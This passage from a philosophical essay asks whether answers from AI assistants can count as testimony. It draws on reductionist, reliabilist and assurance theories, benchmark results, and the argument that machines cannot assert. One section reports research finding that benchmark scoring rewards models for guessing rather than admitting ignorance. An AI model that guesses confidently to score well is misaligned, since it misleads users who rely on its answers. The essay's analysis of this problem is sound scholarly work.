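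Zimmerman objects that nobody would ordinarily call Fred unjustified, since he did what any of us would have done. Faulkner thinks a reductionist could add a reliability condition and handle the case as well as Lackey does. With that condition added, he sees no difference between the two theories.

Lackey's hearer needs less evidence, though, because the speaker's reliability supplies part of the warrant. She only needs enough reason to make believing the speaker not irrational. She might know something about the setting (an astronomy lecture rather than an astrology one), the kind of report (someone's name rather than a UFO sighting) or the kind of speaker (an accountant on taxes). Our year-long user of the medical assistant probably has reasons of this kind, since she knows that it is meant for health questions and that she asked about two very common medicines. Someone who has never heard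 of chatbots and finds one running on an abandoned laptop is closer to the reader of the alien notebook.

### Treating answers as instrument readings

If AI output isn't testimony, perhaps the user should treat it like the reading on a thermometer. Goldberg defines an instrument-based belief as one formed by relying on an instrument's output. He distinguishes it from testimony by who we blame when the belief is false. We can criticise a person for saying something false, but when a computer's output is false, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, not the computer.

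A user who learns that she has been reading an instrument rather than receiving testimony needn't lose any warrant for what she believed. Elizabeth Fricker calls automated railway station announcements "fake testimony" because they sound like someone making a statement, though no one is. But she says a passenger who discovers this has no less reason to believe them.

Ernest Sosa thinks knowledge from instruments is more basic than knowledge from testimony. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) explains that, for Sosa, we reach other people's minds only through language, which is itself a kind of instrument, so knowledge from testimony presupposes knowledge from instruments. Sosa doesn't give instruments the default trust he gives the senses, which evolution has supplied ready to use. He thinks we need a rational basis for accepting a reading, which we build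 up as the instrument keeps giving correct results. His view therefore gives a first-time user less warrant for trusting an instrument than reliabilism might have seemed to.

Fricker argues that reliabilism can't fully explain knowledge from testimony, because it overlooks the fact that using language is a single skill. Whatever equips someone to learn from what others tell her also equips her to tell others things. Testimony differs in this way from a thermometer reading, which people can learn from without being able to produce one themselves.

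Freiman's own objection is that theories of instruments deal with signs, whereas a chatbot produces sentences. When a light on a phone charger turns green, these theories cover whether the light is reliable and whether the user sees it properly, but not the claim "the battery is full". Alan Millar, for instance, holds that we can learn from a fuel gauge because the amount of fuel causes the needle to point where it does. A drug interaction has no such simple connection to a chatbot's sentence about it. Freiman proposes a further category, technology-based beliefs, for claims in natural language that come from something other than a person.

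The contrast between signs and sentences seems too weak to support a new category. A thermometer that says "thirty-eight degrees" aloud is as trustworthy as one that displays the number. Freiman's point about the breadth of what a chatbot can say is stronger. A thermometer measures one quantity, and its manufacturer can state the margin of error. But a chatbot answers questions about drug doses, divorce law and the plots of novels, and there is no reason to expect the same error rate for all of them.

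In an abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), John Greco names four models of how people gain knowledge from generative AI, in which the system is an external instrument, an artificial agent, an extended agent or a group agent. He suggests that different models may suit different technologies. Ted Mark, at the same conference, compares a language model to someone reporting what an expert would say. On his account, the user is justified in believing a claim if the expert is an authority on the subject and would assert the claim, the language model reliably reports the claim's content, and the user justifiably believes that the language model is a reliable reporter. The last condition would satisfy many reductionists.

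### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers of science had met a similar problem with computer simulations, which may run more steps than any person could check. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued that scientists can be justified in believing the results if the simulation is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They called this computational reliabilism and listed four grounds for thinking a simulation reliable. Scientists can check that the program solves its equations correctly and matches observations, test whether the result holds when they change the model, look at how well similar simulations have done, and draw on the judgment of experts.

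Durán extended the view to machine learning in *Beyond Transparency* (2025). On his account, an algorithm's output is justified if the algorithm is reliable, and nobody has to explain how it reached that output. He describes a reliable algorithm as one that people have specified, coded, used and maintained with the help of "reliability indicators", such as formal methods, performance metrics and the competence of the experts involved.

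This approach suits a program that reads X-rays better than a general chatbot, because radiologists can define success and test for it. It also doesn't explain what the indicators contribute. If they are evidence that the algorithm is reliable, a reductionist can use the same list, and the list doesn't support a user who has never heard of the tests. If reliability alone justifies the output, the user doesn't need to have heard of the tests, but we need to know what the algorithm is supposed to be reliable at.

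### Which process has to be reliable?

Suppose testers ask an assistant 1,000 questions about medicines, 900 about common drugs and 100 about rare ones. The assistant correctly answers 882 of the questions about common drugs and 68 of those about rare drugs.

| How we describe the process | Right answers | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Believing this assistant about medicines | 950 of 1,000 | 95% |
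| Believing it about common drugs | 882 of 900 | 98% |
| Believing it about rare drugs | 68 of 100 | 68% |

Suppose a user asks an assistant about a rare drug and gets a true answer. Suppose also that warrant requires a process that is right at least 90% of the time, and that the assistant meets this standard for medicines in general but not for rare drugs. The user then has warrant if her process was believing the assistant about medicines, but not if it was believing the assistant about rare drugs. Both descriptions are accurate. We could also narrow the description until it fits only this answer, which would make her process 100% reliable because the answer was true.

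Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and Zimmerman raises it against Lackey's bird case. Fred relied on the bad method of believing Pauline about birds, but also on the good method of believing people on subjects where Helen calls them experts. Zimmerman asks why the first description should be the one that counts.

A reasonable rule would be to narrow the description until narrowing it further no longer changes the error rate. The drug's rarity changes the error rate a lot, so the relevant figure is 68% and the user lacks warrant, even if she has no idea that the drug is rare. Reliabilists should accept this result, because they already accept that people can have warrant without being able to detect it, and so people must also be able to lose it without noticing. The overall 95% also depends on the mix of questions. If half had been about rare drugs, the same assistant would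 have scored 83%.

It isn't always clear where to stop when applying the rule. Vardi and Sedoc's tests showed that wording can matter as well as subject. At UC Irvine, Nikolaj Pedersen argued that many true beliefs based on AI fall short of knowledge because they are not safe, which roughly means that they could too easily have been false. He draws on research showing that image classifiers can misidentify a picture after pixel changes that no human would notice. A classifier could have an excellent average score even if such changes would have made many of its right answers wrong. How far the argument extends to chatbots depends on how often small changes to a question turn a right answer into a wrong one.

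### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues, gives a reason to think that the line between common and rare drugs in the worked example reflects how the models work rather than our convenience.

Kalai and colleagues begin with text prediction, the first stage of training. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If many birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess at those. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the model's error rate on such facts will be at least about as high as the share of them that appear only once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, we should expect errors on at least about 20% of birthdays, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

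More generally, they show that producing true statements is harder than recognising them. If a model's own probabilities are used to sort an equal mix of true and false statements, its error rate when writing answers will be at least roughly twice its error rate at sorting.

A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", and later training could teach it to do so. But Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a benchmark, a model with a 20% chance of guessing correctly earns 0.2 points on average if it guesses and nothing if it says "I don't know". Developers who want a high score therefore have a reason to build models that always guess.

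Their remedy is to tell the model, in each question, the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer scores one point, "I don't know" scores zero and a wrong answer loses nine, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

### Accuracy, calibration and abstention

Results that OpenAI published alongside that paper show the effect of guessing. SimpleQA contains more than 4,000 short factual questions, each with a single correct answer. Its designers chose the questions to be difficult for the models of 2024.

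| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Right, when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |

o4-mini scores higher than the other model on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. But a user who believed whatever each model told her would be wrong three times out of four with o4-mini and a little over half the time with the other. Users are bad at filtering out wrong answers, and a model that declines to answer does some of that filtering for them. In the worked example, suppose the assistant declined 40 of the 100 questions about rare drugs, including 28 it would have got wrong. It would then be right on 56 of the 60 it answered, or 93%, with no new information about rare drugs.

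To decline the right questions, a model needs to be well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Calibration is different from accuracy. A weather forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains every other day is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training and much less so after the later stages. Vardi and Sedoc found that the confidence a model states in words can be even worse calibrated.

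Some testers have since adopted scoring that penalises errors. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis released AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as health, law and software. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts one, and declining leaves the score unchanged. Scores range from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores zero. Only three of the models in the first round scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon overtook it with 13. It answered 53% of the questions correctly, far more than any earlier model, but when it didn't have the right answer it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining.

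The questions were hard, and the models had to answer them without searching the web, so the scores are weak evidence of how often an assistant is wrong in ordinary use. Developers have also released stronger models since. But the scores varied by subject as well as by model, and in the first round models from three companies led in the six areas tested. A user who chose the model with the best overall score to ask about her medicines might not have chosen the most reliable one for that subject.

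## Assurance views: warrant from a speaker who takes responsibility

Reductionists and reliabilists ask how often the pharmacist and the assistant are each right about medicines, and perhaps what evidence the user has of this. Assurance theorists think these questions leave out the fact that the pharmacist gave the user his word when he said the two medicines were safe together, and so took on some of the responsibility for what she now believes.

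In 1946, J. L. Austin compared saying "I know" to promising. Someone who receives a promise may rely on it and make further promises based on it. Austin thought that someone who hears "I know" may likewise say that she knows, at second hand, and that a speaker who says it lightly may be responsible for getting her into trouble. Angus Ross, Richard Moran, Edward Hinchman, Benjamin McMyler and Paul Faulkner have since tried, in different ways, to explain how a speaker's taking responsibility could support a hearer's belief.

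### Telling someone and merely asserting

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, distinguishes telling a person something from asserting it in their presence. A speaker who tells a hearer something intends him to gain access to a reason to believe it, and to gain that access by recognising that she intends this. She has told him only if he recognises this whole intention.

The last part of the definition separates telling from showing. A colleague who leaves a weather forecast open on your desk may want you to know that she left it there, but your reason to expect rain is the forecast. If she tells you it will rain, she is asking you to believe it on her word.

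A telling can succeed even if the hearer rejects it. Suppose a woman tells a man that it's noon. He understands her, but doesn't think her words give him any reason to believe it. Hinchman says that she has invited him to trust her and he has refused, so she may feel slighted. She would have no such complaint if he doubted only her watch because he had seen her bang it against a lamp-post. A passer-by who overheard her wouldn't slight her by ignoring what she said, either. In Hinchman's terms, telling makes a reason available, and the hearer acquires it only if he trusts the speaker.

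However, trust gives a hearer warrant only if the speaker is trustworthy on the subject and there is no good evidence against her that he ought to have. Hinchman compares trust to memory. A man who remembers eating cereal for breakfast is warranted in believing that he did, without first collecting evidence that his memory is good, but his memory does have to be reliable about such things.

Hinchman's view differs from reliabilism, though it sounds similar, because the only reliability he asks about is the speaker's and because he also requires the hearer to exercise his own capacity for reasonable trust. He raises the generality problem against reliabilists, but his own account faces a version of it, since someone has to decide how broadly to define the subject on which a source must be reliable. He mentions this when discussing memory and doubts that it matters, but the earlier example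 of common and rare drugs suggests that it does.

### A person's word and ordinary evidence

Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) develops Ross's idea that a speaker who tells us something gives us a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Peter Graham illustrates the contrast in his review of Moran's 2018 book *The Exchange of Words* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. If your friend heads for the fridge, obviously wanting another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in it, whether or not he meant you to notice. If he tells you there is beer in the fridge, he has also freely taken responsibility for the truth of what you now believe. Krista Lawlor notes in her discussion of Moran that telling gives us this kind of reason only because the speaker does it freely.

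Moran also argues that a speaker's words would make rather poor evidence. A detective who finds a cigarette butt in an ashtray will trust it less if she learns that somebody left it there so that she would find it and draw a certain conclusion. People always speak deliberately, and often to get someone to believe something. If their words were only evidence of what they think, Moran says, we ought to treat them as tainted, and we would do better to read their minds.

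Graham replies that the cigarette butt makes us suspicious because we imagine someone framing an innocent man. A theist might believe that God deliberately produced all the evidence for the laws of nature so that people could read his thoughts, but she would have no reason to think it fraudulent. For a vast number of beliefs, we can find out what someone thinks only by asking them. These replies seem right. When someone produces evidence on purpose, we need to consider why, because their reason may make the evidence better or worse. A speaker's word may still be a special kind of reason, but Moran's argument doesn't show that it isn't also evidence.

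### What makes an assurance a good reason

Moran accepts that an assurance isn't always a good reason for belief, since a liar can give his word as easily as an honest person. Frederick Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, reads him as proposing two tiers. The speaker's assurance first makes his words a reason to believe, and his sincerity and the care he has taken then determine whether the reason is a good one. On this reading, if a pharmacist guesses and tells a patient that her medicines are safe together, he still gives her a reason to believe it, but a bad one.

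Moran explains why the second tier depends on the first by imagining that you overhear someone say "The rain in Spain falls mainly on the plain". Perhaps they are practising their pronunciation. Until you know whether they are telling anyone anything, it makes no sense to ask how much they know about Spanish weather. The assurance makes their knowledge and honesty relevant.

Schmitt thinks testimony gives a hearer a reason when she believes something because the speaker asserted it, whether or not anyone took responsibility for her belief. People sometimes assert things without assuring anyone of them, as when they answer exam questions or give in to an interrogator. Suppose you overhear someone answer a question, believe the answer, and later learn that the speaker was taking an exam. You might become less confident, especially if the speaker turned out to be a beginner, but you wouldn't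 conclude that you had never had a reason to believe the answer.

### Commitments and norms of assertion

In *Assurance views of testimony*, Philip Nickel divides these theories by where the speaker's responsibility comes from. On what he calls real commitment views, an assurance is a special act that resembles a promise, because the speaker binds herself to particular people, who can then hold her to it. Ross, Moran and Hinchman hold roughly this view. McMyler's version is the strictest. He holds that a testimonial reason exists only because one person gives it to another, who recognises her authority to do so. On his view, a bystander can treat the speaker's words as evidence but can't have the reason she gave her audience.

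Norms of assertion views hold that everyone who asserts something is subject to a rule, such as asserting only what they know or have sufficient reason to believe, and that hearers may expect speakers to follow it. The speaker needn't perform any special act of commitment. Nickel includes himself, Sanford Goldberg and Faulkner in this group.

Faulkner starts from a conflict of interest between a hearer who wants to learn the truth and a speaker who wants to influence him. The speaker may have many reasons for saying something other than that it is true, so the hearer needs a reason to think that she will be truthful now. For Faulkner, this reason comes from affective trust, described earlier, in which we expect someone to do what we depend on them to do because they ought to. The hearer expects the speaker to treat his dependence on her as a reason to be truthful, and this gives him a reason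 to believe what she says.

The distinction matters for machines because a system that can't bind itself to anyone might still produce statements to which the norms of assertion apply. In 2010, Schmitt thought a version based on norms faced fewer difficulties than one based on agreements between people, though he knew of nobody who had endorsed it. Most of the objections below are to real commitment views.

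### Passing the buck and the right to complain

In one of Nickel's examples, Frost tells a friend that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. Macy then challenges the friend to show that this is true. Instead of searching the shelves himself, the friend can answer that Frost told him, and Macy can take the matter up with Frost. If Frost heard it from someone else, Macy may have to trace the claim further back. Philosophers call this epistemic buck-passing, and assurance theorists often treat it as the best evidence for their view.

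McMyler argues that a theory based on evidence can't explain why the friend may pass the challenge on to Frost. If Frost's statement were simply evidence, the friend would have had to collect and weigh it himself, and he ought to defend the conclusion he drew. He may pass the challenge on only because Frost took responsibility for the claim.

We sometimes refer people to things that can't take responsibility, such as a thermometer when someone doubts that it's thirty degrees in the room. But the thermometer will only show the same number again, whereas Macy can ask Frost how he knows and criticise him if he has no answer. Buck-passing is therefore good evidence that people hold speakers responsible for what they say, but weaker evidence that this responsibility supports the friend's belief, because Frost may have no grounds at all.

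The person who passes the buck also has a complaint if the speaker misled him. Hinchman supports this with a case in which a speaker tries to avoid giving anyone such a complaint. Stephen and Anna are on their way home from visiting her parents, and he thinks she was cruel to her mother. Telling her so would start a row, so he muses, as if to himself, that her mother looked sad when they left and that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna learns what he thinks, but she isn't entitled to demand that he justify it, as she would be if he had told her.

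If telling only gave the listener evidence of the speaker's opinion, Stephen would have no reason to prefer musing, since Anna gets that evidence either way. The example is convincing about responsibility. But Stephen expects his musing to change Anna's mind, and Hinchman himself observes that people can find an overheard remark more compelling than one addressed to them. So musing may take away Anna's right to complain but leave her with just as much reason to believe him.

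### Fitting an answer to the person who asked

Nickel offers a better argument that assurance can improve the support for a belief. He adapts a case of Lawlor's in which Henrik finds leftovers in the refrigerator and can't tell whether they are still edible. Serena assures him that they are. In Nickel's variation she says nothing, but Henrik has a brain-wave detector that accurately shows she believes they are edible. He has good reason to trust her, and she is trustworthy.

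Henrik may still not know whether he can eat the leftovers. Serena might be less fussy than he is about what counts as edible, or need less evidence. If he has just had food poisoning, her standard may not be strict enough for him. But when she answers his question, she can take his standards into account. She could even rightly assure him of something she doesn't believe herself, if she knew it met his standards. Nickel takes this idea from Hinchman, who holds that a speaker giving an assurance undertakes to help the hearer know something in light of his needs as well as her own.

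The pharmacist can do the same for our user. He may ask about her age, her kidneys and whatever else she is taking before he answers, so his "yes" applies to her. She would learn less from reading his general opinion of the two medicines.

Still, Henrik seems to benefit from the way Serena fits her answer to his situation, and she could do that without assuring him of anything. If she had written in her diary that the leftovers were safe even for someone getting over food poisoning, Henrik could have learned what he needed by reading it. An assurance theorist can reply that people seldom fit an answer so carefully unless someone is depending on them for it. That is plausible, but it means that assurance often causes well-fitted answers, and the fit can support Henrik's belief whatever caused it.

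### The eavesdropper

The best-known objection comes from Jennifer Lackey. Ben and Kate think they are alone in the office, and Ben tells her that their boss is having an affair with an intern. Ben is right and has excellent grounds. Earl is eavesdropping and comes to believe it too. Earl and Kate know the same things about Ben, are equally good at judging what people say, and have no reason to doubt him. Ben has assured only Kate, but it's hard to see how her belief could be better supported than Earl's.

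Ross and Hinchman answer that the two listeners stand in different relations to Ben. If Kate didn't believe him, she would be challenging his authority, and he could feel slighted. If he turned out to be untrustworthy, she could resent it. Lackey thinks all of this is true of Earl as well. Schmitt thinks Ross and Hinchman can reasonably insist on a difference, because Kate has accepted or turned down an offer that Ben never made to Earl. But he agrees with Lackey that the difference doesn't affect how well supported the listeners' beliefs are. He concludes that testimony can give someone a reason to believe without assuring them of anything.

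Moran instead accepts that Earl gets the same reason as Kate, although only Kate gets the right to complain. Graham explains this by comparing it to speed limits. Only the police can enforce them, but every driver can expect others to keep roughly to the limit, because all drivers know the police are there. Similarly, Kate and Earl can both reason that Ben wouldn't have exposed himself to Kate's complaint unless he had good grounds for what he said.

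This reply is more believable, but it loses much of what made the view distinctive. Earl uses evidence when he infers from Ben's situation that Ben is probably right, so if Kate has the same reason as Earl, hers is evidence too. Graham accepts this result and calls an assurance a distinctive kind of evidence. Moran might point out that Earl learns something only because Ben was assuring somebody. Schmitt replies that this doesn't help, since evidence can depend on an assurance as it can on anything else.

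If an answer was tailored to the person who asked, a bystander can be worse off than that person. The next customer at the pharmacy might overhear that the two medicines are safe together and not realise that the pharmacist had first checked the user's kidney function. Lackey's example avoids this complication, because whether the boss is having an affair doesn't depend on who asks.

### Experiments on bystanders and blame

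Lawlor disagrees with McMyler about bystanders' rights. She holds that someone who gives an assurance is accountable to everyone who hears it, so an eavesdropper may blame the speaker if the assurance is wrong. She also holds that an assurance does more than an assertion, because it is meant to end debate about whether something is true (summarised in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Assurance*). She appeals to the way people ordinarily talk, and Turri's *Assertion and Assurance* (2014) tested her claims in three small online experiments.

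In the experiment on bystanders, 83 people read a story in which Sally privately assures Jeff that the firm NanoGenes is the best biotechnology investment for the coming year, while Penelope eavesdrops from the next room. In one version Jeff invests because of what Sally said and loses all the money, and in the other Penelope does. Participants then said whether the investor could blame Sally for being wrong.

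| Who invested | Said the investor could blame Sally (at least "probably") | Average answer, from −3 (definitely cannot) to 3 (definitely can) |
|---|---|---|
| Jeff, whom Sally assured | 60% | 0.05 |
| Penelope, who eavesdropped | 15% | −1.73 |

These participants agreed with McMyler and Hinchman that an eavesdropper lacks the hearer's right to complain. But Turri asked them about blame, and they might still have thought that Penelope had as much reason as Jeff to believe Sally. Nickel suggests that they were responding to a norm of privacy, because it's intrusive to demand an explanation of a remark made to someone else. Also, 40% denied that even Jeff could blame Sally. Perhaps they thought nobody can vouch for an investment. If so, a story about a plain matter of fact would test the right of complaint better.

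The other experiments tested whether people treat an assurance as stronger than an assertion. In one, 80 people read that Jeff told Sally they would arrive by five o'clock, either with or without the words "I assure you". They were about equally willing to agree that Jeff might change his mind, averaging 0.70 and 0.93 on the same kind of scale. In the other, Sally said either that some leftovers were fine or that she knew they were fine, then invited Jeff to see for himself. Lawlor had predicted that the invitation would sound less natural after "I know". The 82 participants found it natural in both cases, averaging 1.10 after "I know" and 1.00 without it.

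Turri concludes that assuring is just one way of asserting, suited to cases where the listener is likely to be worried. The experiments used a single story, with about 40 people reading each version, so they could easily have missed a modest difference. The results are also a bigger problem for Lawlor than for Moran and Hinchman, who think an ordinary telling carries an assurance even if the speaker doesn't add "I assure you".

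### How far assuring resembles promising

Austin's comparison with promising makes the assurance view attractive because a promise clearly gives its recipient something to rely on. Schmitt argues that the comparison fails in three ways.

A promise needs acceptance. If I offer to weed the garden for Elmer and Alma, and only Elmer accepts, then only he is entitled to count on me. But I can assure someone that it rained in Portland even if she doesn't accept my assurance, as long as she understands what I'm doing. Hinchman partly answers this by holding that a hearer acquires the reason only when he trusts the speaker.

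A promise is also binding even if it was made irresponsibly, so the recipient still has a good reason to rely on it, whereas a careless assurance gives the hearer no good reason to believe anything. Moran's two tiers allow for this, but they do so by treating an assurance differently from a promise.

Other things being equal, an emphatic assurance gives a better reason for belief than a half-hearted one, whereas a half-hearted promise binds as firmly as an emphatic one. If the pharmacist says "I'm fairly sure that's all right", the user should be less confident than if he had said "Absolutely". We would expect this if the pharmacist's words were evidence of how much he knows.

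These differences don't refute the assurance view, but they mean its defenders can't simply appeal to how promises work. They have to explain how an assurance could support a belief.

### Whether taking responsibility bears on the truth

Schmitt argues that assurance can't by itself give a listener an epistemic reason, the kind that supports a belief. Suppose assurance works by agreement. I invite you to trust me, and by accepting you commit yourself to doing so. You then have a reason to trust me, just as you have a reason to come to dinner once you've accepted my invitation. Now suppose someone credibly threatens to hurt you if you trust me. The threat can outweigh your reason, as a similar threat could outweigh your reason to come to dinner. But it has no bearing on whether what I told you is true, so it couldn't outweigh an epistemic reason. Schmitt concludes that the agreement gave you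 only a practical reason.

He then considers the idea that a speaker offers to take responsibility for having spoken properly. By the time she makes the offer, she has either been careful or she hasn't, and your accepting it can't change that. She can only offer to take the consequences later if she turns out to have been careless. She might make the same offer after flipping a coin to decide what to tell you, and nobody thinks the offer would then give you a reason to believe her.

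Hinchman can agree about the coin, because he requires the speaker to be trustworthy. But then her trustworthiness seems to provide the warrant, and her assurance seems to add nothing. Nickel raises this worry too, and tries to address it with his point about fitting answers to hearers.

Hinchman's comparison with memory suggests another answer. He says that someone with evidence that a speaker is reliable doesn't need to trust her and can treat her as a "truth-gauge". Trust is useful to someone without such evidence, and the speaker's telling gives him something to trust. A reliabilist, however, can say that this hearer is warranted because the speaker is reliable, without mentioning assurance. The two theories differ over eavesdroppers. Hinchman thinks eavesdroppers need evidence that the speaker is trustworthy, but Lackey's example favours the reliabilist on this point.

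### Young children

Hinchman's definition of telling seems to require much mind-reading, because the hearer has to recognise that the speaker intends him to gain a reason by recognising that very intention. Nick Leonard, whose objection appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that most children can't think about what people think about other people's thoughts until they are five or six. Many autistic people acquire the ability much later, if at all. Yet a three-year-old can surely learn from her parents that there is milk in the cup.

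Schmitt's last objection is similar. Non-reductionists often argue that nobody has enough first-hand knowledge to support everything they learn from others. But recognising an assurance also requires knowledge of what speakers intend, and small children have very little of it. Adults also absorb many beliefs without noticing that they were told anything. If those beliefs are justified, their justification can't depend on recognising an assurance.

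Hinchman, in *Assertion and Testimony*, replies with another comparison to promising. A mother can promise her son that he may watch a video once he has picked up his Legos. He can't work out her intentions about his planning, but it would be absurd to deny that she has made him a promise. By treating him as someone who can receive promises, she teaches him how promising works. The boy can already recognise her authority, and Hinchman thinks that is enough for telling as well. He adds that even if small children can't take full part in telling, they could still learn from what people say by treating it as evidence.

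The reply about authority works well for a child who looks to his mother for answers. It doesn't help with beliefs that people absorb without noticing, so assurance can explain at most some of what we learn from others. That may be all the view needs, since Nickel defines it as the claim that assurance sometimes provides enough warrant for knowledge. An adult at a pharmacy counter, for example, can easily recognise that someone is giving her his word.

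### Accountable speakers and the Stapel fraud

Joseph Shieber thinks a theory of testimony should serve what he calls the adequacy goal, which is to make it as likely as possible that people believe what they hear only if it is true. Assurances seem to do little for this goal, because speakers often assure us of false things. Nickel objects that the surest way to meet the goal would be to believe nobody. He suggests that we instead accept that we must rely on others, and try to do so in ways that reliably lead to true beliefs. The question is then whether relying on assurances is one of those ways.

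According to one argument for the assurance view, a speaker knows that her hearer may refer challenges back to her, and that she will face criticism if she cannot answer them, so she takes more care to assert only what she has good grounds for. Her hearer can see that she has this incentive, which gives him an additional reason to believe her. Nickel finds versions of this argument in Faulkner and Goldberg. Schmitt also accepts that assurances encourage speakers to be careful, and that a willingness to give one is a weak sign of truth, but he denies that this supports the assurance view.

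Suppose a pharmacist is right 98% of the time when he looks up an answer and 70% of the time when he guesses. If he looks up half of his answers, he is right 84% of the time overall. If the prospect of complaints leads him to look up nine out of ten, he is right about 95% of the time. The improvement comes from his being answerable to his customers. But a customer who overhears him benefits as much as the one who asked, and a reductionist could count the pharmacist's incentive among the user's positive reasons. The argument gives a reason to want speakers who take responsibility, but it treats their responsibility as evidence that they are right.

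The incentive also works only if speakers expect their mistakes to come to light. Nickel describes Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean. In 2011, investigators found that his work rested largely on fraudulent data. Colleagues and doctoral students who had no part in the fraud had believed what he told them, without making checks that would have exposed it. He was highly trained, journals had vetted his work, and his reputation gave him strong reason to be careful about what he vouched for.

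Nickel objects that assurance views seem to approve of the trust Stapel's colleagues placed in him. Hinchman and Moran can deny this. On Hinchman's account, the colleagues gained no warrant from trusting Stapel, because he was untrustworthy. On Moran's account, Stapel's assurances gave them reasons, but bad ones. Both can add that the colleagues were not to blame for believing him.

But these verdicts would not have helped a doctoral student in 2010 wondering whether to believe Stapel's results. She needed to look at the data, and Hinchman's account gives her little reason to, because he thinks that someone who believes a speaker solely on evidence of trustworthiness isn't accepting the speaker's invitation to trust. Nickel concludes that where standards are high, as in science, hearers need substantial independent checks and should give a speaker's assurance much less weight.

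## The case that AI systems cannot give assurance

Philosophers disagree about how much a pharmacist's word adds to a user's warrant for believing what she is told. Whatever it adds, an AI assistant can add the same thing only if it can take responsibility for what it tells her. Robert Sparrow and Gene Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that no machine can take responsibility for what it says.

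They start from what ethicists call the responsibility gap. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, it makes little sense to punish the weapon, but it may also be unfair to punish people who could neither predict nor control what it did. Sparrow and Flenady point out that a system that only gave soldiers a list of targets, which they then attacked as a matter of routine, would be just as troubling. All that system does is tell people things. So they think there is also a testimony gap, in which a machine produces a claim and nobody stands behind it. Their argument runs as follows:

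1. To assert something is to perform an act that one has to answer for.
2. Only a moral agent can answer for its acts.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. So machines assert nothing, and their output is not testimony.
5. So a machine's output, by itself, gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything.

Unless a human being vouches for the machine, they write, its outputs are "evidentially worthless".

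The first premise comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats a claim as a commitment. Someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper commits herself to saying that it conducts electricity and to denying that it is made of aluminium. She also takes on a duty to defend her claim if somebody challenges it, and her listeners keep track of what she is committed to and whether she is entitled to it. On Brandom's view, these connections give a sentence its meaning. He imagines a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but isn't about to grab a favourite toy and run. The child can't really mean it, because she doesn't grasp what she ought to do if it is true.

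### The parrot that says "red"

Brandom also imagines a parrot trained to reliably squawk "That is red!" at red things. The parrot has no idea that red things are coloured or that they aren't green. Brandom compares it to a measuring instrument, which labels things without describing them. Sparrow and Flenady say that AI output, like the squawk, may correspond to the facts but has no conceptual content.

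Yet Brandom grants that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is there, because the two reliably go together, as they would with a photocell. If so, the fifth step of the argument is too strong. Someone who has watched the parrot for a week has good reason to believe, when it squawks, that something red is in front of it, and she doesn't need anyone to vouch for the bird. Sparrow and Flenady's position is very close to this, since they accept that a person may observe a machine's outputs over time, conclude that they track some phenomenon and form beliefs on that basis, as long as the responsibility for doing so rests with her. Reductionists already require users to have such grounds and to take responsibility for relying on them.

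Brandom thinks a human report still supports more than the parrot's squawk does. We can use what a person says as a premise in our own reasoning, whereas from the parrot we learn only that its squawk correlates with red things. In practice the difference seems small, because once the listener has concluded that something red is there, she can work out for herself that it is coloured and not green.

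She can't leave the parrot to defend the claim. Sparrow and Flenady apply John McDowell's distinction between justification and exculpation to people who vouch for machines, and it fits the user as well. If a friend challenges her about the two medicines and she replies that the AI said so, she may have an excuse for her belief, but she hasn't passed the challenge on to anyone who could meet it. So even if the argument is sound as far as its fourth step, she loses epistemic buck-passing and whatever warrant comes from someone's word, but keeps everything she could get from a reliable instrument. An assurance theorist will think this a serious loss, though a reliabilist may think she has lost almost nothing.

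The parrot is also a poor model of a chatbot. It has one squawk, and a listener could discover what that squawk correlates with without knowing any English. An assistant writes sentences that nobody has written before, so the user can't have observed what each one correlates with. She has to rely on a broader pattern, that its sentences about medicines are usually true, and she can't describe this pattern without treating the sentences as meaningful. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that she supplies the meaning herself by reading the output as English. But then the machine's lack of content makes no difference to what she can learn from it. They acknowledge that Cappelen and Dever have defended the opposite view of AI content in a book, but they don't try to answer it.

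### Whether answering for a claim takes a moral agent

The second premise depends on what "answering for" a claim involves. For Brandom, it means defending the claim with reasons, while in the debate about the responsibility gap it means being a proper target of blame and punishment. Sparrow and Flenady connect the two by listing what people can face when they get things wrong: criticism, shame at having missed an obvious detail, no longer being consulted by colleagues and, in cases of malpractice, possible punishment by a professional body.

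Some of these responses seem to need a moral agent, but others don't. Colleagues can stop consulting a man whose memory is failing without blaming him. A mathematician who publishes a flawed proof in good faith has to withdraw it, though few people would say she acted wrongly. If answering for a claim only means giving reasons for it and withdrawing it when those reasons fail, the second premise needs further argument.

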